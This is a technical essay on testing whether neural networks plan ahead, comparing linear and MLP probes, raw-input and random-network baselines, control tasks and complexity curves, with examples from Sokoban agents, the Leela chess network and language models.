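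A tester can limit the rank of a linear probe by writing its weight matrix A as a product LR. The matrix R reduces the activations to r numbers, and L computes all the scores from those numbers. Hewitt and Liang tried ranks as low as 2 on a task with 45 possible answers. The Sokoban task has only five possible answers, so the rank can't exceed five and limiting it further makes little difference.

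Weight penalties add a term to the training loss, either λΣw² (L2) or λΣ|w| (L1). An L2 penalty discourages the large weights needed to amplify faint differences between activations. An L1 penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* used L1 penalties on probes that took 192 numbers from a single square as input, and on others that took all 6,400 numbers in a layer. The penalty matters more for the larger input, where an unrestricted probe could combine information from any squares. Both penalties depend on the scale of the activations. If the network stores the present in large numbers and the future in small ones, a penalty impairs the probe's reading of the future before its reading of the present, so the tester should rescale every activation to the same spread before training.

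Limiting the training data assumes that general rules take fewer examples to learn than memorized answers do. Hewitt and Liang cut their training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then 400 for this reason. This helps less with future moves, because the rules of a game are general too. In the Rule 90 example, 120 pairs of cells could determine the value four steps ahead. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong pairs, so about ten examples are enough in principle to find the right one. An MLP would need more examples than that, but a small dataset doesn't by itself prevent simulation.

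In board games, the most useful limit seems to be on which squares the probe can see. Bush and colleagues compared probes that saw one square, with 160 weights, to probes that saw a 3×3 window, with 1,440. They measured how well each probe predicted that a box would next leave a square upwards, using the F1 score, which combines how often the probe's "up" answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. The wider window raised F1 from 0 to 0.40 on the raw board, but only from 0.91 to 0.93 on the agent's middle layer. Windows of 5×5 and 7×7 continued the pattern. The wider probes could evidently work out something from neighbouring walls and boxes, but this added little to what the agent had already stored at the square itself.

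The activations at one square could reflect the whole position. Each convolution in this agent passes information one square further, and the agent applies its layers nine times per move, which is enough to cross the eight-by-eight board. A small window therefore only prevents the probe from combining information stored at separate squares.

Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, is another popular way to limit a probe, but Hewitt and Liang found that it did not work reliably on MLP probes.

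### Finding futures without training on them

A tester can also avoid training on future labels by fitting a decoder only to present states and then applying it where the network might store future states.

Researchers tried this on Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. They trained a recurrent network to predict from a starting grid how many cells would be alive a few steps later. An encoder turned the grid into activations, and they trained a decoder to turn those first activations back into the starting grid. They then applied the decoder to the network's activations after each later pass. To encourage the network to use one format throughout, they also trained its cell-counting part on starting grids. The decoder had a second training objective, to produce realistic grids from the later activations, because otherwise the decoded cells tended to be halfway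 between alive and dead.

The decoded grids matched the true later grids with average correlations between 0.73 and 0.93, depending on the number of game steps and network passes. The decoder had never seen a later grid paired with its activations, so it had no labels to teach it how to advance the game. If the activations had held only the starting grid in its original format, the decoder should have returned that grid. This mostly rules out that the decoder simulated the game itself, though the reward for realism leaves a small possibility that it did. The correlations are also hard to judge without knowing how well the starting grid alone would match the later ones. The network had to work out the later grids, or something equivalent, to do its task, so the experiment tests the decoder and doesn't show whether networks plan.

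The researchers also tried the method on an AlphaZero-style chess network and found no consistent sign of future positions. They trained the decoder to recover the current board from the first layer and the board after the chosen move from the last shared layer. On the layers in between, it mostly produced the current board with pieces added or missing, seemingly at random, and occasionally showed a legal queen move. This is weak evidence against lookahead, because the decoder can find only futures that the network stores as whole boards. Jenner and colleagues found that Leela stores information about a future move mainly on the square where the piece lands, which a decoder for whole boards could easily miss.

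Reading single activations directly also involves no training. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* with a Sokoban network of the DRC design. Its hidden state has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. They inspected every channel and identified 59 as path channels. Thirty of these represent a single direction, so a high value on a square means that a box or the player will later move that way from that square. The other 29 combine several directions. Some channels are good at predicting moves up to about ten steps ahead, while others predict later moves.

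Taufeeque and colleagues used future moves to check their labels, and anyone who looks through enough channels will find some that match by luck. But there are only 768 ways to pair one of 96 channels with one of eight labels (four directions each for boxes and the player), which leaves much less room for an accidental fit than 160 adjustable weights do. The researchers also found that the results held in four other networks, which they trained independently.

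They then studied the kernels, small grids of weights through which one channel affects another on neighbouring squares. Some kernels extend a path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Others connect channels for different directions so that a path can turn. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels spread back along the path, erasing it. When two routes for a box compete, inhibitory weights let the stronger one suppress the weaker.

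This is better evidence than any probe score because the weights are part of the network and show how it builds the path. The path also affects how well the network plays. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 remaining channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

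They also report that earlier linear probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A fitted probe will use any activation that improves its predictions, whether or not the network uses that activation for the same purpose. Reading channels directly avoids this problem, but it works only if the network keeps its plan in separate channels. This method would find nothing in a network that spreads the same information across many activations.

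### Choosing the form before seeing the results

Before training a probe on any future labels, the tester should write down how the network would probably store the target if it computed it, and choose the smallest kind of probe that could read the target in that form. She should then work out whether that kind of probe could compute the target itself from the present state, in any encoding the network might plausibly use. If it could, as in the rotation example, even a perfect score would not be evidence of lookahead, and she would need a different target or an experiment that changes the network.

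The Sokoban agent's activations are laid out like the board, so a stored route would probably be detectable in the activations at each square along it. The smallest suitable trained probe is therefore the linear one that Bush and colleagues applied to a single square at a time. Because this probe processes each square separately, it can't trace a route across the board. If it still recovers a route, the network must already have brought the relevant information to each square.

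The tester also fixes the window, the weight penalty and the number of training games in advance, and lists the order in which she will try larger forms if the first one fails. If she instead tries many forms and keeps the one with the highest score, she may be selecting the probe that best simulates the game.

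## Controls that show what the probe can do alone

Choosing a weak probe limits what it can compute, but doesn't show how much it contributed to a particular score. Controls measure this by running the same probe where the network can't have computed the answer. If the probe does about as well there, its success on the network's activations is no evidence of lookahead. If it does much worse, the network contributed something, but the tester still has to find out what.

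### The same probe on the raw input

A raw-input baseline is the same kind of probe trained on the network's input instead of its activations, with the same labels and the same split between training and test games. If the activation probe also receives a hint, such as the network's next move, the baseline must receive it too. The tester should tune the learning rate and weight penalty separately for each probe, because a badly trained baseline makes the network's contribution look larger than it is.

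If the probe scores high on the activations and the baseline scores low, this probe could not have predicted the future from the bare position with the data it had, either by simulating or by guessing. If the two scores match, the probe gained nothing from the network, and its success is not evidence of lookahead.

This control is weak because a trained network may store the present in a more useful form than the input does, leaving the probe less to compute. In the world of moving discs that Brodjian and colleagues built, a linear probe recovered the present positions and velocities much better from the trained network than from the raw frames, so it could also forecast better from the network. But the network had learned only to predict the next frame, so a gap between the two forecasts would not be evidence that the network was predicting several frames ahead.

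The same could happen in chess. Jenner and colleagues found 78 attention heads in Leela whose attention follows the legal moves of knights, bishops or rooks. These heads can bring information to each square about which pieces attack it. This information describes the current position, but it helps a probe guess where pieces will land.

A raw-input baseline can also be too weak if the probe receives only part of the board. Leela's input for each square consists of twelve yes-or-no entries for the piece on it, a few entries for castling rights and similar information, and 64 entries that mark which squares some piece could reach from there in one move. A bilinear probe on this input could compare the contents of two squares but would have no information about the pieces on any other, so it couldn't detect a pawn blocking a rook's path. A probe on any network that spreads information across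 the board would probably beat this baseline, whether or not the network looked ahead. A tester whose probe receives only a square or two should also run a baseline that covers a wider area, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban.

### An untrained copy of the network

A randomly initialized copy is a fairer comparison in this respect. The tester builds a network with the same architecture, leaves its weights at their random starting values, feeds it the same positions and trains the probe on its activations. The copy has as many activations as the trained network and passes information between squares along the same connections. If it is recurrent, it also retains traces of earlier inputs. Any advantage that comes only from the trained network's size, connections or memory should therefore largely appear in the copy too.

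Jenner and colleagues used this control for their chess probe. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept about 22,500. To ensure that all of the player's moves in the winning line were hard to find, they discarded any puzzle in which a small network with 390,000 parameters gave any of those moves a probability above 10%. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%. The small network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because nobody could reliably predict the third move if the opponent had several plausible replies.

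The bilinear probe takes the landing square of the first move from Leela's own output and uses it to predict where the third move lands. Another probe of the same form predicts which square the piece comes from. The researchers trained probes for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the remaining 30%. Accuracy for the landing square mostly rose with depth and peaked at 92 ± 1% after layer 12. On a copy of Leela with random weights, it was 15 ± 2%. They concluded that the probe could not be computing the third move entirely by itself.

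This conclusion is right but limited. If the probe had done everything itself, it should have succeeded without Leela's training. But the trained network could still be doing only part of the work, such as identifying attacked squares and trapped kings, while the probe does the rest.

The puzzle selection seems to be better evidence against simulation than the 15% result. The small network has about eight times as many weights as the probe and saw the position in which the player makes the third move, yet it gave the right move a probability of no more than 10%. The probe used activations from two moves earlier, at pairs of squares, and got the landing square right 92% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers selected puzzles that the small network failed, while the probe trained on such puzzles and only had to name a square. But it is hard to believe that the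 probe found these moves from a description of the pieces alone. If it was combining features of the current position, those features must have been nearly enough to identify the third move.

The low score on the random copy may also understate what the probe can do alone. The probe did extract something, because it scored above the 1.6% expected from guessing a square at random. But random layers may scramble the position so badly that a probe fails on them even though it could have used a clean description of the board.

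*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested a probe made of a learned prefix, a series of trained vectors placed before a sentence so that GPT-2 would output a word's part of speech. On the trained model, this probe scored 94.28% and an ordinary MLP probe scored 94.01%. On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the MLP still scored 47.89%, while the prefix scored 13.14%, barely better than always giving the most common answer. The prefix works through GPT-2's own layers, and the researchers suggest that the noise in a random network prevents it from learning. Its low score on the random copy therefore doesn't show that the prefix contributes little on the trained model.

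A tester should therefore first check whether the probe can recover the current positions of the pieces from the random copy. If it can't, she can conclude very little from its failure to predict their later moves. She should also use several random copies, since any one might be unusually good or bad.

The comparison is more informative when the tester makes it separately for each number of moves ahead and each type of position. Cruz did this for puzzles up to seven moves long in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move and every later move lands on a new square. A probe therefore couldn't predict the later moves by naming a square used earlier. Accuracy fell for moves further ahead and was low for the seventh, though still above that of a probe on a random model. Accuracy also dropped sharply at the last layer, which Cruz attributes to the output depending mostly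 on the next move.

Jenner and colleagues report weaker results for the 17% of their puzzles in which the first move and the reply land on different squares. A random-copy baseline for those puzzles alone would show whether Leela's advantage over the random copy shrinks or the moves are harder to predict from either network.

### Why a random network can forecast

In some settings, a linear probe on a random network forecasts well. Reservoir computing is a method that relies on this. A recurrent network with fixed random weights receives a signal u(t) and updates its activations r(t) at each step:

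r(t+1) = tanh(W r(t) + V u(t))

The researcher trains only a linear readout, û(t+k) = A r(t), to predict the signal k steps later, and leaves the random weights W and V untrained. If those weights are scaled suitably, the readout can forecast even some chaotic signals for a while.

The random network keeps a fading trace of recent inputs and combines them in many nonlinear ways. If future values depend smoothly on recent ones, some weighted sum of these combinations will approximate those future values, and training the readout finds that sum.

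The Rule 90 example shows how little the random part has to do. Predicting a cell four steps ahead means computing the XOR of two present cells, a and b, which no linear probe on the cells can do. Now add a single unit with arbitrary weights, r = ReLU(0.7a + 0.4b − 0.5). A linear probe that reads a, b and r can compute

2a + b − 5r

When both cells are 0, r is 0 and the result is 0. When only a is 1, r is 0.2 and the result is 2 − 1 = 1. When only b is 1, r is 0 and the result is 1. When both are 1, r is 0.6 and the result is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. The linear probe therefore predicts four steps ahead perfectly, although nobody trained the unit to do anything. Most other weights would work too, as long as the unit's response to the two cells together is not just the sum of its responses to each. (Units that mix all sixteen cells would make the task harder, and the probe would generally need many of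 them.)

Copies of a network with random weights are a demanding control for some networks and an easy one for others. In a video model or a robot simulation, similar inputs tend to have similar futures, so the random copy should score well. In a chess puzzle, moving one pawn can change the winning line. Random combinations of the pieces are unlikely to include the combinations that matter, so a low score from the random copy is unsurprising.

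If the probe does as well on a copy of the network with random weights as on the trained network, its score doesn't support the claim that training produced lookahead. If it does much worse on the random copy, training made future moves easier to predict, but it may have done so by improving how the network represents the current position rather than by teaching it to look ahead.

### Control tasks with random labels

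Control tasks keep the trained network and change the labels. Hewitt and Liang developed them for language. In the real task, the probe labeled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label from the same 45, with roughly the same frequencies, and the word kept that label wherever it occurred. The network can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorize which label goes with each word.

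They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

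The four probes score about the same on part of speech. The control task shows that the large MLP could have reached a similar score by memorizing words, so its 0.1-point lead over the linear probe is not evidence that the network stores anything the linear probe missed.

Bilinear probes can also memorize a lot. In another task, the probe had to identify the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control task randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always pick the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word. A bilinear probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of only 6.6 points.

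Smaller hidden layers and weight decay raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also worked for part of speech, but made the probes much worse at finding grammatical dependencies. Early stopping didn't help. Dropout raised the bilinear probe's selectivity to 16.7 but slightly lowered the selectivity of both MLPs on part of speech.

High selectivity rules out the explanation that the probe succeeded by memorizing labels for individual words. But selectivity also depends on the network, as Li and colleagues showed when they gave their prefix probe a similar control task. The probe scored 74.48% on the trained GPT-2, which made it the least selective of their three probes. If success on the control task depended only on the probe, it should have done about as well on a random network, but its score fell to 7.66%. The MLP's score also fell, from 69.58% to 45.71%.

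A probe has to recognize a word before it can recall the word's label, and a trained network may make words easier to recognize. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the activations. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points less selective. They suggested that this might be because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Selectivity is safest for comparing probes on the same activations. Comparing it across layers or networks mixes the probe's ability to memorize with how easily it can recognize the items.

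Random labels have a more basic problem for future moves, because they test whether a probe can memorize rather than whether it can simulate. Suppose a tester gives each of the 65,536 Rule 90 configurations a random bit as its label, trains an MLP on half of them and tests it on the rest. The held-out labels are independent of the ones it learned, so it scores about 50%. On the real task of predicting four steps ahead, it scores 100%. Its selectivity is therefore about 50 points, close to the maximum, even though the network only copied its input and the probe did all the forecasting.

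A control task with random labels doesn't show whether a probe can simulate on its own, even when the labels repeat. The tester could give a random label to each of the 32 possible patterns of the five cells around cell i. An MLP with two hidden units would be too small to memorize most such tables, but two hidden units are enough to compute XOR. Shrinking the probe to make it more selective can therefore remove its ability to memorize without removing its ability to simulate.

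### Matching the control to the suspected shortcut

Control tasks are more useful when they test a specific alternative explanation. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a study of language models that write out their reasoning. They copied activations from the written reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, then trained linear probes on those activations to predict whether the answer would be correct.

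Activations from early in the reasoning were more likely to produce the right answer, so a probe could have done well just by detecting how early its input came. The researchers used two controls to check for this. One gave all activations at the same position the same random label. The other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke the link between the labels and individual questions.

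AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.836 with the real labels, 0.615 with random labels for each position and 0.552 with the shuffled labels, so very little of the real probe's score came from knowing the position's success rate. The result was weak for Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba, on one task about causal judgement. The probe's AUROC there was 0.524, slightly lower than that of the control probe trained on random labels for each position.

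A researcher could use shuffled labels to test how well the square where the first move lands predicts the square where the third move lands. She would group puzzles by the first move's square and shuffle the third-move squares within each group. A probe trained on these labels can learn which third-move squares are common in each group, but not how the third move depends on the rest of the position. With roughly 16,000 training puzzles and 64 squares, the groups would average about 250 puzzles. Grouping by piece type as well would make the control stricter. If the real probe does much better than the one trained on shuffled labels, the first move's square alone doesn't explain its success, but the probe might still be computing the third move itself from the rest of the board.

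### Labels from altered rules

A control task that tests whether the probe can simulate the game itself should require it to simulate something the network had no reason to compute. The following design is a new proposal. The tester changes the rules of the game and labels each position with what would happen k steps later under them, but still gives the probe activations from the ordinary game.

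In Rule 90, each cell becomes the XOR of its left and right neighbours. Under an altered rule, it could become the XOR of its left neighbour and the cell two places to its right. Four steps of the altered rule give

x_{i−4} ⊕ x_{i+8}

compared with x_{i−4} ⊕ x_{i+4} under the real one. Both targets are the XOR of two present cells, so they are equally hard for a probe that starts from the present.

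An MLP with two hidden units scores 100% on both the real and the altered target, whether the network only copies its input or also stores the real future. This shows that the probe can simulate four steps by itself, which the random-label control did not show. Because the MLP's scores are the same in both cases, the tester needs a weaker probe. A linear probe trained by logistic regression scores 100% on the real target and about 50% on the altered one if the network stores the real future, and is at chance on both if the network only copies its input.

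In Sokoban, the tester could change the rules so that a pushed box slides until something stops it, and ask which squares the boxes will occupy after a few steps. She would proceed as follows:

1. Save the network's activations in ordinary games, as before.
2. From each saved position, let the network play k steps under the real rules and k steps under the altered ones, and record both outcomes.
3. Keep only positions in which the outcomes differ, and use these for both tasks. Otherwise a probe could succeed on the altered task by reading out the real future.
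4. Train a large model on the raw board to predict each outcome. If one is much easier to predict, change the altered rule until they are about equally hard.
5. Train the same probe on both tasks and compare its scores on held-out levels.

The fourth step matters because the network may behave erratically in a game it has never played. The altered future would then be hard for anyone to predict, so the probe's low score on it would be uninformative.

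If the probe does well on the real future and badly on the altered one, a general ability to simulate from the present doesn't explain its success. But the network's features may suit the real rules, and a probe that completed the real simulation from such features would show the same gap. For example, Leela's attention heads for knights would be of little use in a variant where knights moved differently.

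To reduce this problem, the tester can keep the real rules and change the player. She labels each position with the moves another agent would make, and uses only positions where both agents make the same first move and then diverge. Features that describe the rules help the probe predict either agent's moves, and so does knowing the first move. If the probe still predicts the network's own moves better, that would be harder to explain without lookahead, though the network's features might be better suited to predicting its own typical moves. This control could also miss real lookahead, because a network that considers several lines of play may store some of the other agent's moves too.

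### When the network plays the wrong move

Another control is to test the probe on positions where the network chooses the wrong move. This can rule out the explanation that the probe succeeds only by reading the chosen move and working out what usually follows, because such a probe should go wrong on these positions.

The puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues, which Leela solves in an intermediate layer but not in its final output, seem ideal for such a control. The researchers found them by applying Leela's output stage to each layer's activations to see which move it favoured. The solution usually began with a check or a capture, and in 68.3% of these puzzles Leela played a quiet move instead. A probe that followed Leela's choice would therefore tend to predict the wrong line.

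Even on puzzles that Leela fails to solve, bilinear probes predicted the third move of the correct line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that it solves. Accuracy could be lower on the unsolved puzzles even if Leela stores the line just as clearly. Probes on a random copy of Leela also did worse on them, which suggests that their third moves are harder to predict in general. The probes also had fewer unsolved puzzles to train on, 8,648 compared with 23,601 solved ones.

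The result rules out the explanation that the probe worked out the third move from Leela's final choice, but not the explanation that it used the correct first move. The researchers gave the probe the true landing square of that move, because Leela's own output would have supplied the wrong one. The activations that the probe reads also often still favored the correct move. In 63.4% of the puzzles, it remained the top choice inside the network until the very last part of the final layer, well after the layers in which Leela's lookahead seems to take place.

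A tester could train the probe only on puzzles that Leela solves, then test it on the others without retraining. She could also give the probe the landing square of the move Leela plays as a hint. If the probe still predicted the third move of the correct line, that prediction couldn't have come from the hint. If it switched to a plausible continuation of Leela's move, that would suggest either that the network stores both lines or that the probe builds a continuation from whatever first move it receives. Repeating the test on a random copy of the network, and on puzzles where no layer favours the correct move, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

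## Plotting accuracy against probe complexity

A control run at one probe size can mislead, because a larger or smaller probe might give the opposite result. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) tested how well probes could predict the average mass of the atoms in a molecule after everything that a linear function of the molecule's composition could account for had been removed from a network's activations. A linear probe had an R² of about −0.003, no better than always guessing the average. Gradient-boosted trees, which are much more flexible, reached between 0.68 and 0.95 on the same activations, because they rebuilt the target from nonlinear traces that the removal had left behind.

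A tester who tried only the linear probe would have concluded that the information was gone, while one who tried only the trees would have concluded that most of it was still there. Neither probe is the right size in any absolute sense, so a tester can instead train probes of many sizes and plot their accuracy against a measure of their capacity, which gives a complexity curve. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the same accuracy can be different evidence depending on how complex a decoder is needed to reach it.

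### Pareto probing

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) developed this idea for language models in *Pareto Probing*. They argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity is a sensible goal alone. A researcher who wants only accuracy will keep enlarging the probe and end up measuring how much information the sentence contains about the answer, since under a weak assumption the activations contain just as much. A researcher who wants only simple probes will find that the best "representation" is a one-hot encoding of the words, which involves no language model at all. A word's identity alone is usually enough to predict its part of speech, and a lookup table that gives each English word its most common training label is right 86% of the time.

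Their method has five steps.

1. Choose a task and several representations to compare. They started with parts of speech and with labels for the grammatical relation between two words, in five languages. The representations included BERT, a Google model whose activations for a word depend on the whole sentence, and fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers.

2. Choose a measure of complexity. For a linear probe with weight matrix W they used the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values:

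   ‖W‖_* = σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …

Each singular value measures how strongly the probe responds to one independent direction in the activations. The norm is small if the probe uses few directions and uses them weakly.

3. Train many probes that trade accuracy against complexity. Each linear probe minimizes

   −Σ log p(correct label | h) + λ‖W‖_*

With λ = 0 the probe is unrestricted, and larger values force it to be simpler. They trained 50 such probes for each combination of language, representation and task, and another 50 with limits on the rank.

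4. Plot every probe as a point, with complexity on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Together, the optimal points form the Pareto frontier.

5. Summarize the frontier by its hypervolume, which here is the area under it. If accuracy is 0.5 up to half of the maximum complexity and 0.9 from there on, the hypervolume is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7. The area is finite only if complexity has a maximum, so they capped the nuclear norm at 400. They advise against publishing the number without the curve.

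For MLPs, Pimentel and colleagues replaced the nuclear norm with a measure of how well the probe can memorize. They shuffled the labels in the training set, trained a probe of the same design on them, and used its accuracy on those shuffled labels as the measure of complexity. Unlike in Hewitt and Liang's control task, a word's label could differ from one occurrence to the next, so the probe couldn't do well by learning one label per word. They trained 50 MLPs for each combination, with up to five hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units.

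The part-of-speech results looked absurd. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, at every value of the nuclear norm, either fastText or the one-hot encoding beat BERT. MLPs with little ability to memorize did as well as the other MLPs, so the curves were nearly flat. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the tasks being too easy and switched to dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the word that each word in a sentence depends on. In English, BERT's hypervolume was now 0.57 and fastText's was 0.40. In Finnish the figures were 0.51 and 0.38, though in Marathi fastText stayed slightly ahead, at 0.27 to 0.25.

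Tests for lookahead are likely to have the same problem. If the future square is easy to guess, the curves for a planning network and for the bare board will nearly coincide, and we will learn nothing about the network from comparing them.

### Two curves for future moves

Pareto probing compares representations with each other. For lookahead, the comparison that matters is between the network's activations and its raw input, and the method adapts easily:

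1. Before training anything, fix the target, the split between training and test games, and a series of probe sizes, such as MLPs with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 hidden units.
2. At each size, train one probe on the activations and one on the raw input, with the same hints and several random seeds.
3. Work out the score that guessing can reach, using the most common answer and any known shortcut, such as naming the square of the first move.
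4. Find the smallest size at which the raw-input probe clearly beats guessing, by a margin chosen in advance. Call this size c*.
5. Base any claim of readout only on the activation probes smaller than c*.

A probe of this kind with complexity below c* can't do anything useful with the bare position, so it can't be computing future moves from it. Above c*, the probe can do at least part of that computation, which may account for some of any further gain in accuracy on the activations. If the activation probe scores 80% just below c* and 95% well above it, the 80% is the evidence that it reads future moves from the network.

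The threshold depends on the amount of training data as well as the size of the probe. A raw-input probe that fails after training on 3,000 games might succeed after 30,000, so it should have at least as many examples as the activation probe, and preferably more.

The network may also store the current state in a more convenient form than the input does, so that a probe on the activations can start simulating at a size well below c*. To help detect this, the tester can plot a third curve by training the same series of probes on the activations with labels from altered rules. If those probes start to succeed at a size smaller than c*, she should use that size as the limit instead.

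### Reading the curves

| Probe on activations | Probe on raw input | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| High at the smallest sizes, then flat | Low until much larger sizes | The network stores the future, or features of the present that nearly determine it |
| Rises with size | Rises at the same sizes | The probe does the work |
| Rises with size | Rises only at larger sizes | The network did part of the work, or stores the future in a nonlinear form |
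| High at every size | High at every size | The target is easy to guess or to compute |
| Low at every size | Low at every size | Probes of this kind can't predict the target from either source |
| Low at every size | Rises with size | The network has discarded or scrambled what the probe needs |

The third row is the hardest to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes properties that a representation encodes from those merely computable from it, and a complex probe can succeed in either case. A curve that stays low for linear probes and jumps at the first few hidden units is consistent with both. The network might store the future as the XOR of two activations, as Othello-GPT does with the colour of a disc, or it might store two facts about the present that the probe combines. If the jump comes below c*, the network has contributed something, but we can't tell from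 the curves which of these it is.

A curve that stays low is informative mainly as evidence that a weak probe isn't the explanation. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) reports that linear probes recovered physical quantities from the image model DINOv3 much less well for intense cases than for moderate ones. The researchers replaced the linear probe with a two-layer MLP and then with a small transformer, but the error on intense cases remained substantially higher. They concluded that the activations themselves resolve those cases poorly. Another probe might still succeed, but the failure of two larger ones makes that less likely.

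### Widening the probe's view in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues published enough scores to draw the beginning of both curves for one target, the direction in which a box will next leave each square. For a probe that sees a single square of the agent's middle layer, the F1 scores for "never", up, down, left and right average to a macro F1 of

(0.994 + 0.913 + 0.926 + 0.925 + 0.916) / 5 = 0.935

For the same kind of probe on the raw board, they give

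(0.963 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.308) / 5 = 0.254

The zeros occur because a linear probe that sees only one square of the raw board can give just one answer for each of that square's seven possible contents. It answers "right" for some contents and never chooses up, down or left.

The same averaging for the other layers and for a 3×3 window gives:

| Probe input | One square | 3×3 window | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
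| Raw board | 0.254 | 0.523 | 0.269 |
| Layer 1 | 0.868 | 0.937 | 0.069 |
| Layer 2 | 0.935 | 0.947 | 0.012 |
| Layer 3 | 0.874 | 0.939 | 0.065 |

The raw board has seven numbers per square instead of 32, so its probes have 35 and 315 weights. Yet the raw-board probe with 315 weights does far worse than the activation probe with only 160. Activation probes with 5×5 and 7×7 windows have 4,000 and 7,840 weights, again with little gain in accuracy.

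By the two-curve procedure, the raw-board probe starts to succeed at the 3×3 window, so a claim of readout should rest on the single-square score of 0.935 rather than the slightly higher 0.947. The lower score is still strong evidence. The agent could instead be copying facts about neighbouring squares to each square, with the probe adding them up. Those facts would have to be considerably more useful than the raw contents of the neighbouring squares, which the 3×3 probe on the raw board can also add up, because that probe reaches only 0.523.

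All of these probes are linear, so the curve shows how accuracy changes with how much of the board a probe takes as input, but not with how the probe combines those inputs. It therefore doesn't show how large an MLP on the raw board would have to be to predict the pushes. This omission would matter if the claim relied on an MLP probe, but it matters much less for a linear probe with 160 weights.

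Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent stores these predictions at individual squares. The evidence for this is strongest in layer 2. In layers 1 and 3 the wider window adds almost 0.07, so either some of the information is stored at neighbouring squares or the wider probe computes a little of the prediction itself. Bush and colleagues also trained a variant of the agent that has nine layers and passes through them once per move. There, single-square probes for box pushes did much better than the raw-board baseline only in layers 6 to 8, where a wider window also added little. A tester should therefore plot a separate curve for each layer, because averaging over layers would hide these differences.

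### A plateau without a second curve

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, published complexity curves for language models but no curve for the raw input. They asked whether the activations a model computes while reading a prompt already reveal properties of the whole response, before the model has written any of it. They tested six properties:

| Property of the response | Prompts | Possible answers | Size where scores level off |
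|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | General instructions | A number | About 16 |
| Number of reasoning steps | Maths problems | A number | About 16 |
| Animal that appears in a story | Opening sentences | Four animals | About 32 |
| Option chosen after an explanation | Common-sense questions | Five options | About 32 |
| Whether the chosen option is correct | Medical and science questions | Yes or no | About 8 |
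| Whether the model judges a claim correctly | Factual claims | Yes or no | About 8 |

The models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, each in a base version and one fine-tuned to follow instructions. The probes were MLPs with one hidden layer of 1 to 1,024 units. For response length and reasoning steps, their predictions correlated strongly with the true values in the fine-tuned models and more weakly in the base models. For the other four properties, the probes had F1 scores above random guessing on both versions. They also did better than chance on a second dataset for the same task, such as a different collection of maths problems. These scores are for the best-performing layer and hidden size, but Dong and colleagues also varied hidden size separately and found that performance levelled off before 128 units on every task.

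Dong and colleagues read the plateau as a sign that the patterns are salient and that simple probes can extract them. The plateau does show that extra capacity doesn't improve accuracy, but the probes are simple only in a relative sense. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, so a probe with eight hidden units has about 33,000 weights, roughly 200 times as many as the single-square Sokoban probe. Dong and colleagues also infer that some properties are more complex than others, because the curves level off at different probe sizes. This may partly reflect the number of possible labels, since a probe generally needs more hidden units to separate five options than two.

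Without a probe on the prompt for comparison, the plateau can't show that the model had worked out anything about its response. A request to explain the importance of the oceans usually gets a longer answer than a request for a capital city. A complicated maths problem takes more steps than a simple one, and a model is more likely to get an obscure medical question wrong. A small probe could learn these regularities from features of the prompt. Its accuracy would level off once it had enough units to express them, and comparing it with random guessing wouldn't reveal that it had learned only these regularities.

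Two other results from Dong and colleagues don't fill the gap. The probes did poorly on the earliest layers, which they take as evidence of learned computation instead of simple statistical correlations. But the probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt, and the first layers have had little opportunity to bring information there from the other words, so an early layer is not a fair substitute for the full prompt. They also found that probes predicted response length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it. They see this as implicit planning that the model can't report, but a probe would also do better than the model's own estimate if it had learned from many examples how long answers to different kinds of question tend to be.

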